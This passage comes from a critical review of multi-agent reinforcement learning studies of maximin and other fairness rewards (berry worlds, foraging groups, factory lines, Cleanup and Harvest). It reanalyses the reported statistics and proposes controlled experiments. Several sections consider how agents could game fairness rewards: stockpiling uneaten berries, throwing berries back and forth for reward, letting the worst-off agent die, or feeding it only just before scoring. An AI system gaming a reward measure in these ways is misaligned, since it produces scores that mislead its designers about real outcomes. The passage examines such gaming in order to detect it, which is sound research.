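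| Bonus and penalty for a fall, but baseline pay for eating | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the program penalises falls, feeding the worst-off neighbour earns more reward than eating, but only because eating is rewarded less than in the baseline. The last row shows a hypothetical society with the bonus and the baseline's reward for eating, where an agent that considered only immediate reward would eat the berry itself. If the program penalises missed chances, throwing the berry earns more than eating it even with the baseline's reward for eating (0.9 against 0.6). The released code should show which rule the agents learned from.

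A penalty for falls in the minimum would punish the worst-off agent for getting hungrier on its own turn, because hunger alone lowers the minimum. Under a penalty for missed chances to help, an agent that carries a full bag of berries risks a penalty on every turn. It can avoid most of that risk by always eating its berries at once, since it is then rarely in a position to help. Both problems follow from the rules as written, and Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri do not report whether their agents responded to them.

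### The results

RAWL·E societies did better on every average reported in the full version of *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, values above 0.8 are large and values below 0.2 are negligible.

| Measure | Allotment: baseline → RAWL·E | d | Capabilities: baseline → RAWL·E | d |
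|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 → 10.82 | 3.09 | 5.81 → 7.69 | 3.71 |
| Minimum berries eaten | 3.79 → 4.50 | 0.27 | 3.62 → 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Gini index, well-being | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 1.58 |
| Gini index, berries eaten | 0.14 → 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 → 59.80 | 0.64 | 35.25 → 37.05 | 0.45 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 → 20.60 | 0.14 | 16.52 → 16.96 | 0.04 |
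| Episode length | 47.36 → 48.19 | 0.11 | 38.07 → 40.50 | 0.18 |

Minimum well-being rose by 51% in the allotment world and 32% in the capabilities world, both statistically significant at the 1% level. The minimum number of berries eaten rose by 19% and 10%, but neither rise was significant. Total berries eaten did not differ significantly either, although the paper's summary cites higher consumption as evidence of greater social welfare.

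These gains did not lower the average well-being of the three better-off agents. That average, calculated by subtracting the minimum from the total and dividing by three, rose from 14.8 to 16.3 in the allotment world and stayed at 9.8 in the capabilities world. The fall in the Gini index therefore doesn't come from levelling down.

RAWL·E agents also followed throwing norms more often. The average count rose from 26.3 to 41.9 in the allotment world and from 14.6 to 26.6 in the capabilities world. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri also report that these norms had higher "fitness" among RAWL·E agents. This is weaker evidence because fitness is how often agents use a norm multiplied by the reward it brings, and that reward includes the maximin bonus. A throwing norm that earned the bonus would have higher fitness even if agents used it no more often.

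Some norms depend on neighbours' need, such as one in which an agent throws if it has high health and a medium number of berries while its neighbours' well-being is low. But in the capabilities world the RAWL·E agents also arrived at a more general norm, which is to throw if health is high. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri count this generality as a strength because the norm covers more circumstances. The norm also applies whether or not anyone is hungry, as one would expect from agents that earn 0.5 for any throw. However, the researchers obtained it by merging more specific norms, so it may leave out some detail.

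### Whether the hungriest agent ate more

A large rise in the rewarded minimum with only a small, insignificant rise in berries eaten is what gaming would produce. The well-being formula makes gaming possible because an agent can earn the bonus by throwing a berry to another agent who never eats it.

However, a recipient gets a reward of 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it to another agent, so agents are unlikely to let berries pile up for long. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri do not report how many of the thrown berries the recipients ate, which would show whether this was the case.

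Their significance test is also less informative than it looks. With 2,000 independent episodes per society, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations would be more than eight standard errors from zero, and almost any test would detect it, so theirs must have used far fewer data points. They probably averaged the episodes at each step, as they did in their plots of well-being, and compared 50 step averages from each society. The same difference would then be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

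The standard deviations support this reading. If agents eat at a steady rate, the running count of berries eaten rises linearly from zero, and its standard deviation across the steps is about 0.58 times its average. The reported standard deviations for berries eaten are 0.60 to 0.67 times the averages. If the test did compare step averages, it treated the normal rise in the count during an episode as noise. In both societies, the hungriest agent would also have eaten about twice the reported number of berries by the final step.

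Minimum well-being has a much smaller standard deviation, 0.23 in the baseline allotment society. If that figure also describes 50 averages over many episodes, it is a poor measure of how much individual episodes vary. The effect sizes of 3.09 and 0.27 would then mostly reflect how the two measures change over time, and comparing them would exaggerate the difference between the gains in well-being and in food.

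It is more useful to compare each rise with the room for improvement. In the baseline allotment society, the average agent ate 18.94 / 4 ≈ 4.74 berries and the hungriest ate 3.79. Dividing the same food equally would have raised the minimum by only 0.95, and in the RAWL·E society it was higher by 0.71, or 75% of that gap. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

| World and measure | Baseline minimum | Baseline average | RAWL·E minimum | Share of gap closed |
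|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allotment, well-being | 7.18 | 12.88 | 10.82 | 64% |
| Allotment, berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.74 | 4.50 | 75% |
| Capabilities, well-being | 5.81 | 8.81 | 7.69 | 63% |
| Capabilities, berries eaten | 3.62 | 4.13 | 3.98 | 71% |

By this standard the hungriest agent gained at least as much in meals as in well-being. RAWL·E societies also ate more in total, so redistribution doesn't account for the whole gain, but the extra food was a small part of the total. The Gini index for berries eaten also fell, which suggests that agents ate the berries others shared with them.

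These figures are evidence against the view that RAWL·E agents raised the score without feeding anyone. They are far from conclusive, because the paper doesn't state how many times Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri trained each type of society. If they trained each only once, the 2,000 test episodes measure two trained groups precisely but don't show whether retraining would give the same result.

### Health figures that do not fit the results

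The reported results don't match the listed settings. The reported minimum well-being is between 5 and 11, and the average episode ended after 38 to 48 steps. But an agent that starts with the listed health of 5.0 and loses 0.01 per step can go 500 steps without food, and would still have 4.5 after 50 steps. With these settings, no agent could die, every episode would last 50 steps, and the minimum well-being would never fall below 450.

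The appendix lists other settings that Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri tried. Even with the harshest combination, a starting health of 5.0 and a loss of 0.1 per step, an agent would survive 50 steps without food, so no episode could end early. Either the list is wrong about the runs that produced the results, or the program measures health on a different scale.

The discrepancy leaves unclear how many days of well-being a berry was worth, which matters for judging whether the agents gamed the measure. Suppose the agent with the lowest well-being in the allotment world also ate the least. If a berry is worth ten days, as the listed values imply, the 3.64-day rise in its well-being equals about a third of a berry. The agent ate 0.71 more berries than its baseline counterpart, so it must have been carrying fewer. That would mean the agents were converting food into health, not stockpiling it.

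If health fell by 0.1 per step instead, a berry would be worth only one day. The same 3.64 days would then consist of 0.71 berries eaten and almost three more in the bag, which would be heavy stockpiling. Berries regrow only when somebody eats one, so there are never more than twelve, and the agent with the fewest can hold at most three. Holding almost three would be close to that limit, which makes the stockpiling explanation hard to believe, but only the settings the program used can rule it out.

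### What else could explain the sharing

Even if the hungriest agents did eat more, the maximin bonus may not be the reason. RAWL·E agents differ from the baseline agents not only in the bonus but also in their rewards for picking up and eating berries and their penalty for failed attempts. Any of these differences could make them throw berries more often, and more throwing alone could help the worst-off in these worlds, since the agents with berries to spare are usually better off.

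Two missing control groups would separate these causes. One would have RAWL·E's lower rewards and smaller penalties for mistakes but no bonus, while the other would have the bonus with the baseline's rewards. If the group without the bonus shared as much as RAWL·E, the bonus would have little effect. If the group with the bonus and the baseline's rewards shared that much, the bonus alone would be enough to produce the sharing.

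The reward of 0.5 for every throw further complicates the comparison. Two agents with a berry each can throw them back and forth and each earn 0.5 per step without feeding anyone. A baseline agent earns 2.0 for finding and eating a berry, so throwing earns more if finding and eating one takes over four steps. A RAWL·E agent earns 1.6, so its threshold is 3.2 steps. Even if the real number of berries eaten by the end was twice the reported average, an agent in the allotment world ate only about one every five steps.

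Passing berries in this way would game the reward for throwing, not the maximin bonus. Agents in both societies could do it, but RAWL·E agents have a stronger incentive. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri count how often agents use throwing norms but not who catches the berries, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents did this. A cleaner test would give no reward for throwing, so that the maximin bonus was the only incentive to share.

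They report that their results held across the settings they tried, including groups of two agents, smaller grids and 8 or 16 berries. This makes it less likely that a lucky choice of grid produced the result. But they don't list the reward table among the settings they varied, so the same confounds were presumably present every time.

### A second experiment in which the minimum barely moved

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compares a maximin bonus with bonuses based on other principles. In its berry world, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can again throw berries to each other across the grid. The experiment ran for 1,000 episodes, each lasting until every agent had died or 200 steps had passed.

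Woodgate and Ajmeri trained five types of agent. Egoists learn only from the environment's reward. Utilitarian agents also receive a bonus when the group's total utility rises and a penalty when it falls. Maximin agents receive the same bonus and penalty for changes in the lowest utility. Egalitarian agents receive the bonus when the sum of everyone's distances from the average utility shrinks, and the penalty when it grows. PriENE agents, which use the authors' proposed method, receive the average of the signals from the different principles.

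The results are average numbers of berries accumulated, except for the Gini index and the length of the episodes:

| Measure | Egoist | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Maximum | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
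| Episode length | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

The maximin society had the highest total, but its poorest agent accumulated only 0.03 berries more than the poorest egoist. The society as a whole accumulated 10.39 more than the egoist society. The richest agent accounted for 2.47 of these and the agents in the middle for 7.89. Longer survival explains much of the increase, because episodes lasted 12% longer than among the egoists, while agents accumulated only about 3% more berries per step.

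The minimum stayed flat even though it had room to rise. In the egalitarian society, the poorest agent accumulated 3.23 berries, 57% more than the poorest egoist. That society also had the lowest total of the five, and its richest agent had 6.20 berries fewer than the richest egoist. Because the poorest agent gained, this was redistribution with some waste rather than pure levelling down.

Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and give no standard deviations, significance tests or number of training runs. They emphasise that PriENE raised the minimum more than maximin did, but maximin hardly raised it at all. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral research, Woodgate (2025) goes further and claims that PriENE societies were fairer and more sustainable than societies with a single principle. However, the egalitarian society had a higher minimum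 than the PriENE society.

### Few later tests

Nobody seems to have independently replicated either experiment. The University of Bristol's research portal lists three Scopus citations for *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* and two for *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*. Woodgate plans to study how context affects the choice of principle, to combine rewards for good behaviour with explicit prevention of bad outcomes, and to move to more realistic settings. She doesn't mention rerunning the berry worlds with further controls. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also uses a maximin objective in social dilemmas, but it optimises policies for the whole group's score instead of giving each agent a bonus.

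### Why the maximin society's poorest agent gained so little

One explanation is that the reward and the results table use different measures. The bonus depends on each agent's utility, which Woodgate and Ajmeri define by its resources and well-being, while the table reports accumulated berries. If "accumulated" means the berries an agent picked up itself, the table leaves out any it received from others. Other agents could then have given the poorest agent many berries without raising the reported minimum.

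The two measures may also count different agents. The utility formula includes only the living, whereas the table reports the minimum at the end of an episode, when many agents may have died. If that minimum includes the dead, an early death would fix it for the rest of the episode, while the bonus would depend on the next-poorest survivor. This would be consistent with the longer episodes and the gains in the middle of the distribution. It would also be consistent with agents exploiting the loophole in which survivors gain when the worst-off agent dies, but the same results could arise if the poorest agent died before any others had learned to help it.

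The maximin reward signal may also have been too weak to learn from. A maximin agent gets no bonus for feeding the second-poorest agent or one of two agents tied for last place. An egalitarian agent gets a bonus whenever a berry goes from someone clearly above the average to someone clearly below it, so it gets feedback on far more of its throws. This could explain why the egalitarian society raised the minimum when the maximin society did not.

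Chance could account for a difference as small as 0.03. If the minimum varied between episodes with a standard deviation of only one berry, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 1,000 episodes would be 0.045. Training adds more random variation, because neural networks that start from different random values can learn different behavior. Running more test episodes with the same networks would not measure this variation.

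The agents may have gamed the bonus. They could have raised the lowest utility with berries that nobody ate, or by letting the poorest agent die. Readers can't confirm this from the published table, because it omits the lowest utility, which the bonus rewarded.

A single experiment could separate these explanations if it recorded the lowest utility and the fewest berries eaten, both with the dead included:

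| Explanation | Lowest utility, compared with egoists | Fewest berries eaten | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different measures | Higher | Higher | Only the count of accumulated berries stays flat |
| Weak signal | Unchanged | Unchanged | Both rise when the bonus is larger or more frequent |
| Chance | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | The gap changes sign between training runs |
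| Gaming by stockpiling | Higher | Unchanged | The poorest agent ends with uneaten berries |
| Gaming by letting agents die | Higher only if the dead don't count | Unchanged or lower | The poorest agent dies earlier than among egoists |

The researcher would train each society perhaps twenty times with different random seeds and treat each training run, not each episode, as one data point. Agents in every society would earn the same rewards for picking up and eating berries, and nothing for throwing them. One group of societies would have no bonus. Others would have maximin bonuses of, say, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6, with dead agents counted as zero in some runs and left out in others. Another group would receive bonuses of the same size and frequency at random moments, to check whether extra reward alone changes behaviour.

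Another group could receive the bonus only when the lowest number of berries eaten rises. If the poorest agent in this group ate more while the poorest agent in the ordinary maximin groups did not, the bonus would be strong enough to teach sharing, and the problem would be the measure of well-being. The program should also log who throws each berry, who catches it and whether the recipient eats it. Researchers could then distinguish a berry that fed the worst-off agent from one that stayed in that agent's bag until the episode ended or one that two well-fed agents threw back and forth.

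## Experiments in which the whole group is trained on the minimum

Under a group minimum reward, every agent's only reward is the score of the worst-off agent. This removes the conflict an agent faces when it receives a bonus for raising the minimum but also has its own reward to protect. In some studies, agents learn from this shared score by trial and error. In others, a single controller decides for everyone, and researchers can prove how close it comes to the highest possible minimum.

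### Four foragers with one score

In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (2025), Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze trained groups of four agents to collect food on a grid. All four agents received the same score: the average amount collected (MEAN), the smallest amount (MINIMUM) or the largest (MAXIMUM). If the agents collected 2, 6, 8 and 12 pieces, each would score 7 under MEAN, 2 under MINIMUM and 12 under MAXIMUM.

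One set of experiments used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the agents with the best scores and randomly mutates the copies. Each population of 100 agents evolved for 50,000 generations. The agents foraged in groups of four for 100 time steps in a room of 16 × 16 squares, where they could beep to each other and hand food to an agent directly in front of them. Some groups were clones of one agent, and others were four different members of the population.

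The other set used Q-learning on an 8 × 8 grid that every agent could see in full. An agent gave away one piece of food by moving into another agent. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 50 steps each. Either one policy controlled all four agents and chose among 256 joint moves, or each agent learned its own policy. Schossau and colleagues repeated every experiment 40 times.

Clones trained on MINIMUM collected about as much food in total as clones trained on MEAN, and both collected more than the other groups. The MINIMUM clones also shared the food almost equally. Groups of different agents trained on MINIMUM shared it less evenly than the clones, but more evenly than similar groups trained on MEAN or MAXIMUM. In the Q-learning experiments, agents under central control collected more food in total than agents under independent control, whichever of the three scores they were trained on. Under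 central control, agents trained on MINIMUM again collected about as much as those trained on MEAN, and both collected more than those trained on MAXIMUM.

If food is distributed evenly and the total hasn't fallen, the poorest agent must have gained, so the result isn't levelling down. But the evidence that the total didn't fall is only that a statistical test found no significant difference. Schossau and colleagues required a p-value below 0.001 to allow for multiple comparisons. With 40 runs on each side and normally distributed results, the averages would have to differ by more than one standard deviation to have an even chance of meeting that threshold. MINIMUM could therefore have reduced the total food somewhat without the test detecting it.

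The text is also unclear about which type of control gave the more even distribution in the Q-learning experiments. It names "decentralized (group-level)" control, but everywhere else "group-level" refers to central control. Under either reading, MINIMUM gave the most even distribution and MAXIMUM the least even.

In a second task, agents had to cross an intersection and earned more the sooner they reached their goal. MINIMUM again produced a more even distribution and better group performance, especially under group-level selection. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on agents being able to hand over food.

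According to the paper's summary, these agents outperform ones "pursuing purely selfish strategies". The experiments don't test this, because they compare three ways of scoring a team and never reward an agent for its own food alone.

### Equality among equals

In the genetic experiments, the four foragers started in the four corners of a square room full of food. Each could clear a quarter of the room, which would divide the food equally and also be an efficient way to collect it. Cloning alone doesn't guarantee an equal split, since clones trained on MAXIMUM collected very unequal amounts. But no agent was slower than the others or started in a poorer area, so the agents never had to give up much food to help a weaker one. The berry worlds of the Bristol experiments were harder in this respect, because some agents had access to fewer berries.

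The limited food supply may also have hidden a trade-off between equality and the total food collected. If every free square of the 8 × 8 grid starts with food and none grows back, there are only 60 pieces to collect, and the four agents have 200 moves between them. MEAN and MINIMUM could then tie because both groups nearly empty the grid.

The Q-learning agents stored their policies in a table with an entry for each arrangement of the grid they had met. To save memory, the program deleted entries unused for 2,000 episodes. Schossau and colleagues note that this method assumes fixed starting positions. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a route, and an even distribution of food doesn't show that it would respond to a neighbour in need. A better test would make one agent slower after training and check whether the others brought it food. The published graphs show how much food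 each agent had, but not how much of it came from others.

### What each agent learns from a shared score

When a whole team receives one score, each agent has to work out which of its own actions contributed to it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Using the minimum as the shared score makes this problem worse. In the group with 2, 6, 8 and 12 pieces, only the first agent can raise the score by finding more food. The other three can raise it only by giving food to the first.

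Under MEAN, every extra piece adds 0.25 to the score, whoever finds it. Under MINIMUM, an extra piece adds 1 if the poorest agent finds it and nothing otherwise. If all four agents are equally likely to be the poorest, and ties are rare, an agent's extra piece also adds 0.25 on average. But it changes the score in only a quarter of episodes, so the agent needs more experience to distinguish the effect of its own foraging from chance. If the same agent is always the poorest, the others learn nothing from their own foraging.

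Early training can be especially slow. If each of four untrained agents has a 50% chance of finding any food, the group minimum is above zero in only 1 of 16 episodes, while the average is above zero in 15 of 16. The foraging task avoids this problem because food is everywhere.

Whether an agent can idle without losing reward depends on how the worst-off agent gets its food. A forager that collects nothing lowers the whole group's reward, because the minimum falls to zero unless another agent feeds it. But once it has more than the poorest agent, it can stop collecting without reducing anyone's reward. The even distributions of food suggest that agents seldom did this. MAXIMUM is the only reward scheme under which Schossau and colleagues mention agents that collected little. Under that scheme, agents can raise the reward by keeping out of the best forager's way or giving it food.

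Idleness is easier to see in a task where the team's score doesn't depend on who does the work. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, simulated a hospital team of three agents that had to fetch equipment, compress a patient's chest and give rescue breaths. All three received the same reward for progress. The researchers measured the division of labour by Jain's index, which for workloads w₁, w₂ and w₃ is

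(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)² / [3(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)].

The index equals 1 if everyone does the same amount and 1/3 if one agent does everything. Agents trained only on the team's reward completed the task in 83% of episodes, and their average index was 0.33. That average would mean one agent did all the work, but the reported standard deviation of 0.10 requires some values below 1/3, which no division of work can produce. The program may have recorded a zero for episodes in which nobody completed any work.

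Ekpo and colleagues then added a penalty that grew during training while the index stayed below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the index averaged 0.93 and the agents completed the task in 86% of episodes, so sharing the work did not visibly harm the patient. The results for a threshold of 0.75 appear inconsistent. The index reportedly met the threshold in 99% of episodes, which would make its average at least 0.74, but the reported average is 0.67. The method aims to equalise work rather than raise the well-being of the worst-off.

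Central control helps with credit assignment because the controller knows what all the agents did. An independent learner can't tell whether the score rose because of its own move or a teammate's random experiment. In the foraging task, central control was better under all three scores, so this difficulty affects shared rewards in general. But the number of joint moves grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with four moves each would have over a million.

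Another remedy is to mix individual and team rewards, as OpenAI did with a "team spirit" setting that changed during training. Schossau and colleagues, who describe this approach, prefer MINIMUM because it has no such setting to tune. A mixture would also bring back the private interests that a group minimum removes.

### Calculating the highest minimum

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, avoided trial and error altogether. They assumed that a central planner already knows how the environment works and what every action is worth to each agent. The planner maximises

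min over i of u_i + (ε/n) × (u₁ + … + u_n),

where u_i is agent i's expected discounted return, n is the number of agents and ε is a very small positive number. The second term breaks ties in favour of the higher total. With ε = 0.01, the allocation (3,9,9) scores 3.07 and (3,3,3) scores 3.03, so levelling down no longer goes unpunished. Zhang and Shah prove that the best policy under this objective is Pareto efficient: no other policy makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. But (3,3,15) also scores 3.07, so the extra term still does nothing to protect one of the richer agents from another.

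To find the best policy, Zhang and Shah use a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Suppose a machine can serve job A or job B at each step. Each use earns 1 for A or 3 for B. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted uses of the machine add up to 20. If f_A and f_B are the discounted uses by each job, the planner (leaving out the tie-breaking term) solves:

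maximise z, subject to z ≤ f_A, z ≤ 3f_B and f_A + f_B = 20.

The variable z can't exceed either job's return, so maximising z maximises the lower of the two. The solution is f_A = 15 and f_B = 5, which gives both jobs a return of 15. The machine therefore serves A with probability 15/20 = 0.75. A planner that maximised the total return would always serve B and leave A with nothing.

In a larger environment, the programme has a variable for every combination of state and action, and a constraint for every state that keeps the frequencies consistent with how the environment moves between states. It finds the exact optimum but soon becomes too large to solve. Zhang and Shah therefore recast the problem as a game between a planner, who chooses a policy, and an opponent, who picks an agent. The planner's payoff is that agent's return, so the opponent always picks the worst-off agent.

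In the machine example, the planner might start with "always serve A". The opponent names B, which gets nothing. The planner adds its best reply, "always serve B", and solves the small game that contains only these two policies. The solution is again to serve A with probability 0.75. Neither side can improve on this, so the algorithm stops. In each round, the planner's reply maximises a weighted sum of the agents' returns, which existing methods can handle. Only the weights change between rounds, as the opponent shifts them towards the agents with low returns.

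Zhang and Shah combine policies by averaging their action probabilities in each state. In larger environments, this doesn't generally produce the average of the policies' returns because, as Mandal and Gan point out, an agent's return is not a linear function of the policy. A planner can get that average by mixing the policies' state-action frequencies, or by drawing one policy at random for the whole run.

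Zhang and Shah tested their methods on a simulated factory line, in which each work cell counted as an agent and could pass resources to its neighbours. A cell's reward was the number of partly finished products it processed. These are the expected returns with four cells and 20 units of resources:

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 180.41 | 198.45 | 216.49 | 234.53 | 829.88 |
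| Highest total | 117.44 | 184.20 | 290.69 | 444.08 | 1,036.41 |
| Highest minimum | 250.59 | 250.59 | 250.59 | 250.59 | 1,002.36 |

Maximising the minimum more than doubled the worst cell's return compared with maximising the total, and the total fell by only 3.3%. Every cell also did better than it did without transfers. This setting favours the minimum because a production line is only as fast as its slowest cell, whereas a hospital or an economy can produce a lot even when somebody in it does badly.

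The linear programme took over 22 minutes on this problem. The game method, with some approximations, took 35 seconds and reached a minimum of 239.87, about 4% lower. With six cells and 18 units of resources, the problem had around 50 million combinations of states and actions, and the game method took 43 minutes.

These guarantees apply to a central planner. Agents that act separately can follow its policy without loss if the policy is deterministic, but a random policy may require coordination. Suppose two agents share a machine that jams if both use it. A planner can flip one coin and give each agent the machine half the time. If each agent flips its own coin, each gets the machine to itself only a quarter of the time. Zhang and Shah prove that the best separate policies do no better than the central policy and no worse than a version of it in which each agent randomises alone.

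### Learning the highest minimum

A planner seldom knows the environment in advance. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that learns from experience. It is a policy gradient, which means that it adjusts a policy's parameters θ in small steps towards higher returns. Each round has five steps:

1. The controller runs its current policy for a batch of episodes.
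2. It adds up every agent's rewards in each episode.
3. It averages these totals over the batch and finds the agent with the lowest average.
4. It computes a gradient from that agent's returns alone: the average over episodes of R × Σ ∇ log π(a|s), where R is the agent's total reward in the episode, π(a|s) is the probability of the action taken in each state, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode.
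5. It moves θ a small distance along the gradient.

The fourth step makes actions more likely if they occurred in episodes that went well for the worst-off agent. Since one policy makes all the decisions, every decision that helped gets some of the credit. The third step averages before it takes the minimum, so the method maximises the minimum expected return rather than the expected minimum return.

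The machine example shows how the method can overshoot. Suppose each episode has one use of the machine, and the policy serves A with probability 0.7. The expected returns are 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so the update favours A. If the probability rises to 0.8, the returns become 0.8 and 0.6, and the next update favours B. The probability moves back and forth around 0.75 unless the update steps get smaller.

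By chance, the controller can also pick the wrong agent as the worst-off. Suppose two agents have true average returns of 5.0 and 5.2, and each agent's return varies independently between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. In a batch of 20 episodes, the better-off agent has the lower average about 26% of the time. Ju and colleagues call their gradient estimate unbiased, but they define this as approaching the true value as the number of episodes grows without limit, which doesn't guarantee accuracy in a small batch. The controller is most likely to pick the wrong agent when the agents are almost equally well off, which is also when the mistake does the least harm.

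Ju and colleagues give no convergence rate for this method. Their proof covers another algorithm, which estimates the environment from experience and plans as if it were as favourable as the data allow. This optimism makes the controller try actions it knows little about. For the maximin objective, the leading term of the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes grows no faster than

H² × S × √(A × K),

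apart from constants and logarithms, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The guaranteed average shortfall per episode shrinks with √K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a controller that observes every agent's reward.

The experiments used randomly generated problems with two states, two actions, two agents and three steps per episode. The optimistic algorithm came very close to the best policy after about 550 episodes. The policy gradient came close within 1,000 rounds of 20 episodes each, or up to 20,000 episodes. Each result comes from ten runs with different random seeds. Both methods worked as intended in these experiments, but the problems are tiny, and the two "agents" only receive rewards while the controller makes every decision.

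Mandal and Gan had already proved the same rate for the minimum and for generalised Gini welfare. Their bound for the Nash product grows exponentially with the number of agents, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. With returns of up to H, however, the product of n returns can reach H^n, so the shortfall is measured in units that grow rapidly with n, and the exponential bound does not mean that the minimum is that much easier to learn. Ju and colleagues instead maximise the sum of the logarithms, which has the same best policy, and the leading term of their bound grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Their result requires every agent's return to stay above some positive level.

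The bounds for the minimum don't increase directly with the number of agents, but they do depend on the number of actions. If each of n agents chooses among A actions, the controller has A^n joint actions, and Mandal and Gan note that the bound then grows exponentially with n. This is the same obstacle that the foragers' controller faced in practice.

Mandal and Gan also consider recipients who stay for many episodes and care about their total across them, so taking turns is acceptable. For this more lenient standard, they improve the bound by a factor of H. Their algorithm again sets a learner against an opponent that puts more weight on agents that are doing badly.

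### Ties, and a signal for everyone else

Methods that search for the right weights can find them and still learn an unfair policy. In the machine example, weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B make both choices worth 0.75 per use. Always serving A, which leaves B with nothing, then gives the same weighted sum as the fair mixture, so a learner that maximises this sum could end up with either. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) solves this by adding a small reward for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. In its example, the best policy divides its choices equally between two actions. With the added reward, the learner's probability of choosing each action approaches 0.5 as the weight on entropy approaches zero.

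Generalised Gini welfare, which weights worse-off agents at least as heavily as better-off ones, can give the better-off agents something to learn from. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the allocation (3,6,9) scores 1.8 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 4.5. An extra unit for the second-worst-off agent adds 0.3 to this score but nothing to the minimum. However, the guarantee for the worst-off is weaker, because large enough gains for other agents can outweigh a loss for the worst-off.

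Ju and colleagues list *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zimmer, Glanois, Siddique and Weng (2021), among the studies that apply this measure to the agents' expected returns, and add that it gives no regret bound. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) describes work in which two neural sub-networks jointly optimise efficiency and equity under generalised Gini welfare, leximin or proportional fairness (the Nash product in logarithmic form). *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines its fairness objectives, which include the minimum and generalised Gini welfare, over expected returns. A policy can score well on such objectives even if some agent does badly in every episode, as long as it is not always the same agent.

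### A common goal with a bad measure

When every agent is rewarded with the group minimum, none of them can gain by hoarding at the expense of the worst-off. This makes cooperation easier to learn, but it also prevents the experiments from showing whether a maximin reward would lead an agent with private interests to share.

A common goal does not protect against a badly chosen measure either. Suppose the measure is health plus berries carried, and stockpiling food gives a higher minimum than sharing meals. A linear programme that maximises the minimum will always choose stockpiling, even if the hungriest agent eats less. An imperfect learner might not discover stockpiling and might settle on sharing instead. A proof that an algorithm finds the highest minimum is therefore reassuring only if the measure is right.

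The foraging, factory and randomly generated experiments all report the quantity that the agents or the controller maximised. None compares it with a held-out measure, so the results can't show whether gaming occurred. Even a measure as simple as food collected could be gamed in the foraging task if the score depends only on the final amounts, because it wouldn't reflect how long an agent went without. Three agents standing next to a fourth could leave it with nothing until the last four steps, then give it one piece each per step, for a total of 12, and earn the same as if they had shared from the start. Schossau and colleagues have put their data online. Rerunning the task with a log of each transfer and the lowest amount held at every step would show whether the groups shared throughout or only just before scoring.

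## Experiments with other fairness rewards in social dilemmas

Most experiments on fairness among agents with private interests use rewards other than maximin. Many take place in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Some rewards penalise inequality, while others favour worse-off agents without giving them strict priority. The experiments show how agents respond when a measure of fairness affects their reward. In one experiment, low earners appear to have attacked high earners to narrow the gap between them.

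### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of this research uses two games that appear in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the apples' growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Agents can remove the waste, but they earn nothing for it and can't pick apples in the meantime. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the orchard while others clean.

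In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more uneaten apples remain nearby. Once agents have eaten every apple in an area, none grow there again. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples, but other agents may eat the apples that one agent leaves.

Hughes and colleagues used groups of five agents, each of which learned its own policy. The agents could fire a beam that fined any agent it hit. In some later versions, the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps. The worst-off agent in Cleanup is likely to be one that spends its time cleaning, while in Harvest it may be one that holds back or starts far from the apples.

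### Envy and guilt as rewards

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of inequity aversion that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. If r_i is what agent i earns and N is the number of agents, the agent's adjusted reward is

r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises the agent for having less than others, and the β term for having more. Hughes and colleagues liken these to envy and guilt. Agents earn apples at different times, so the penalties compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

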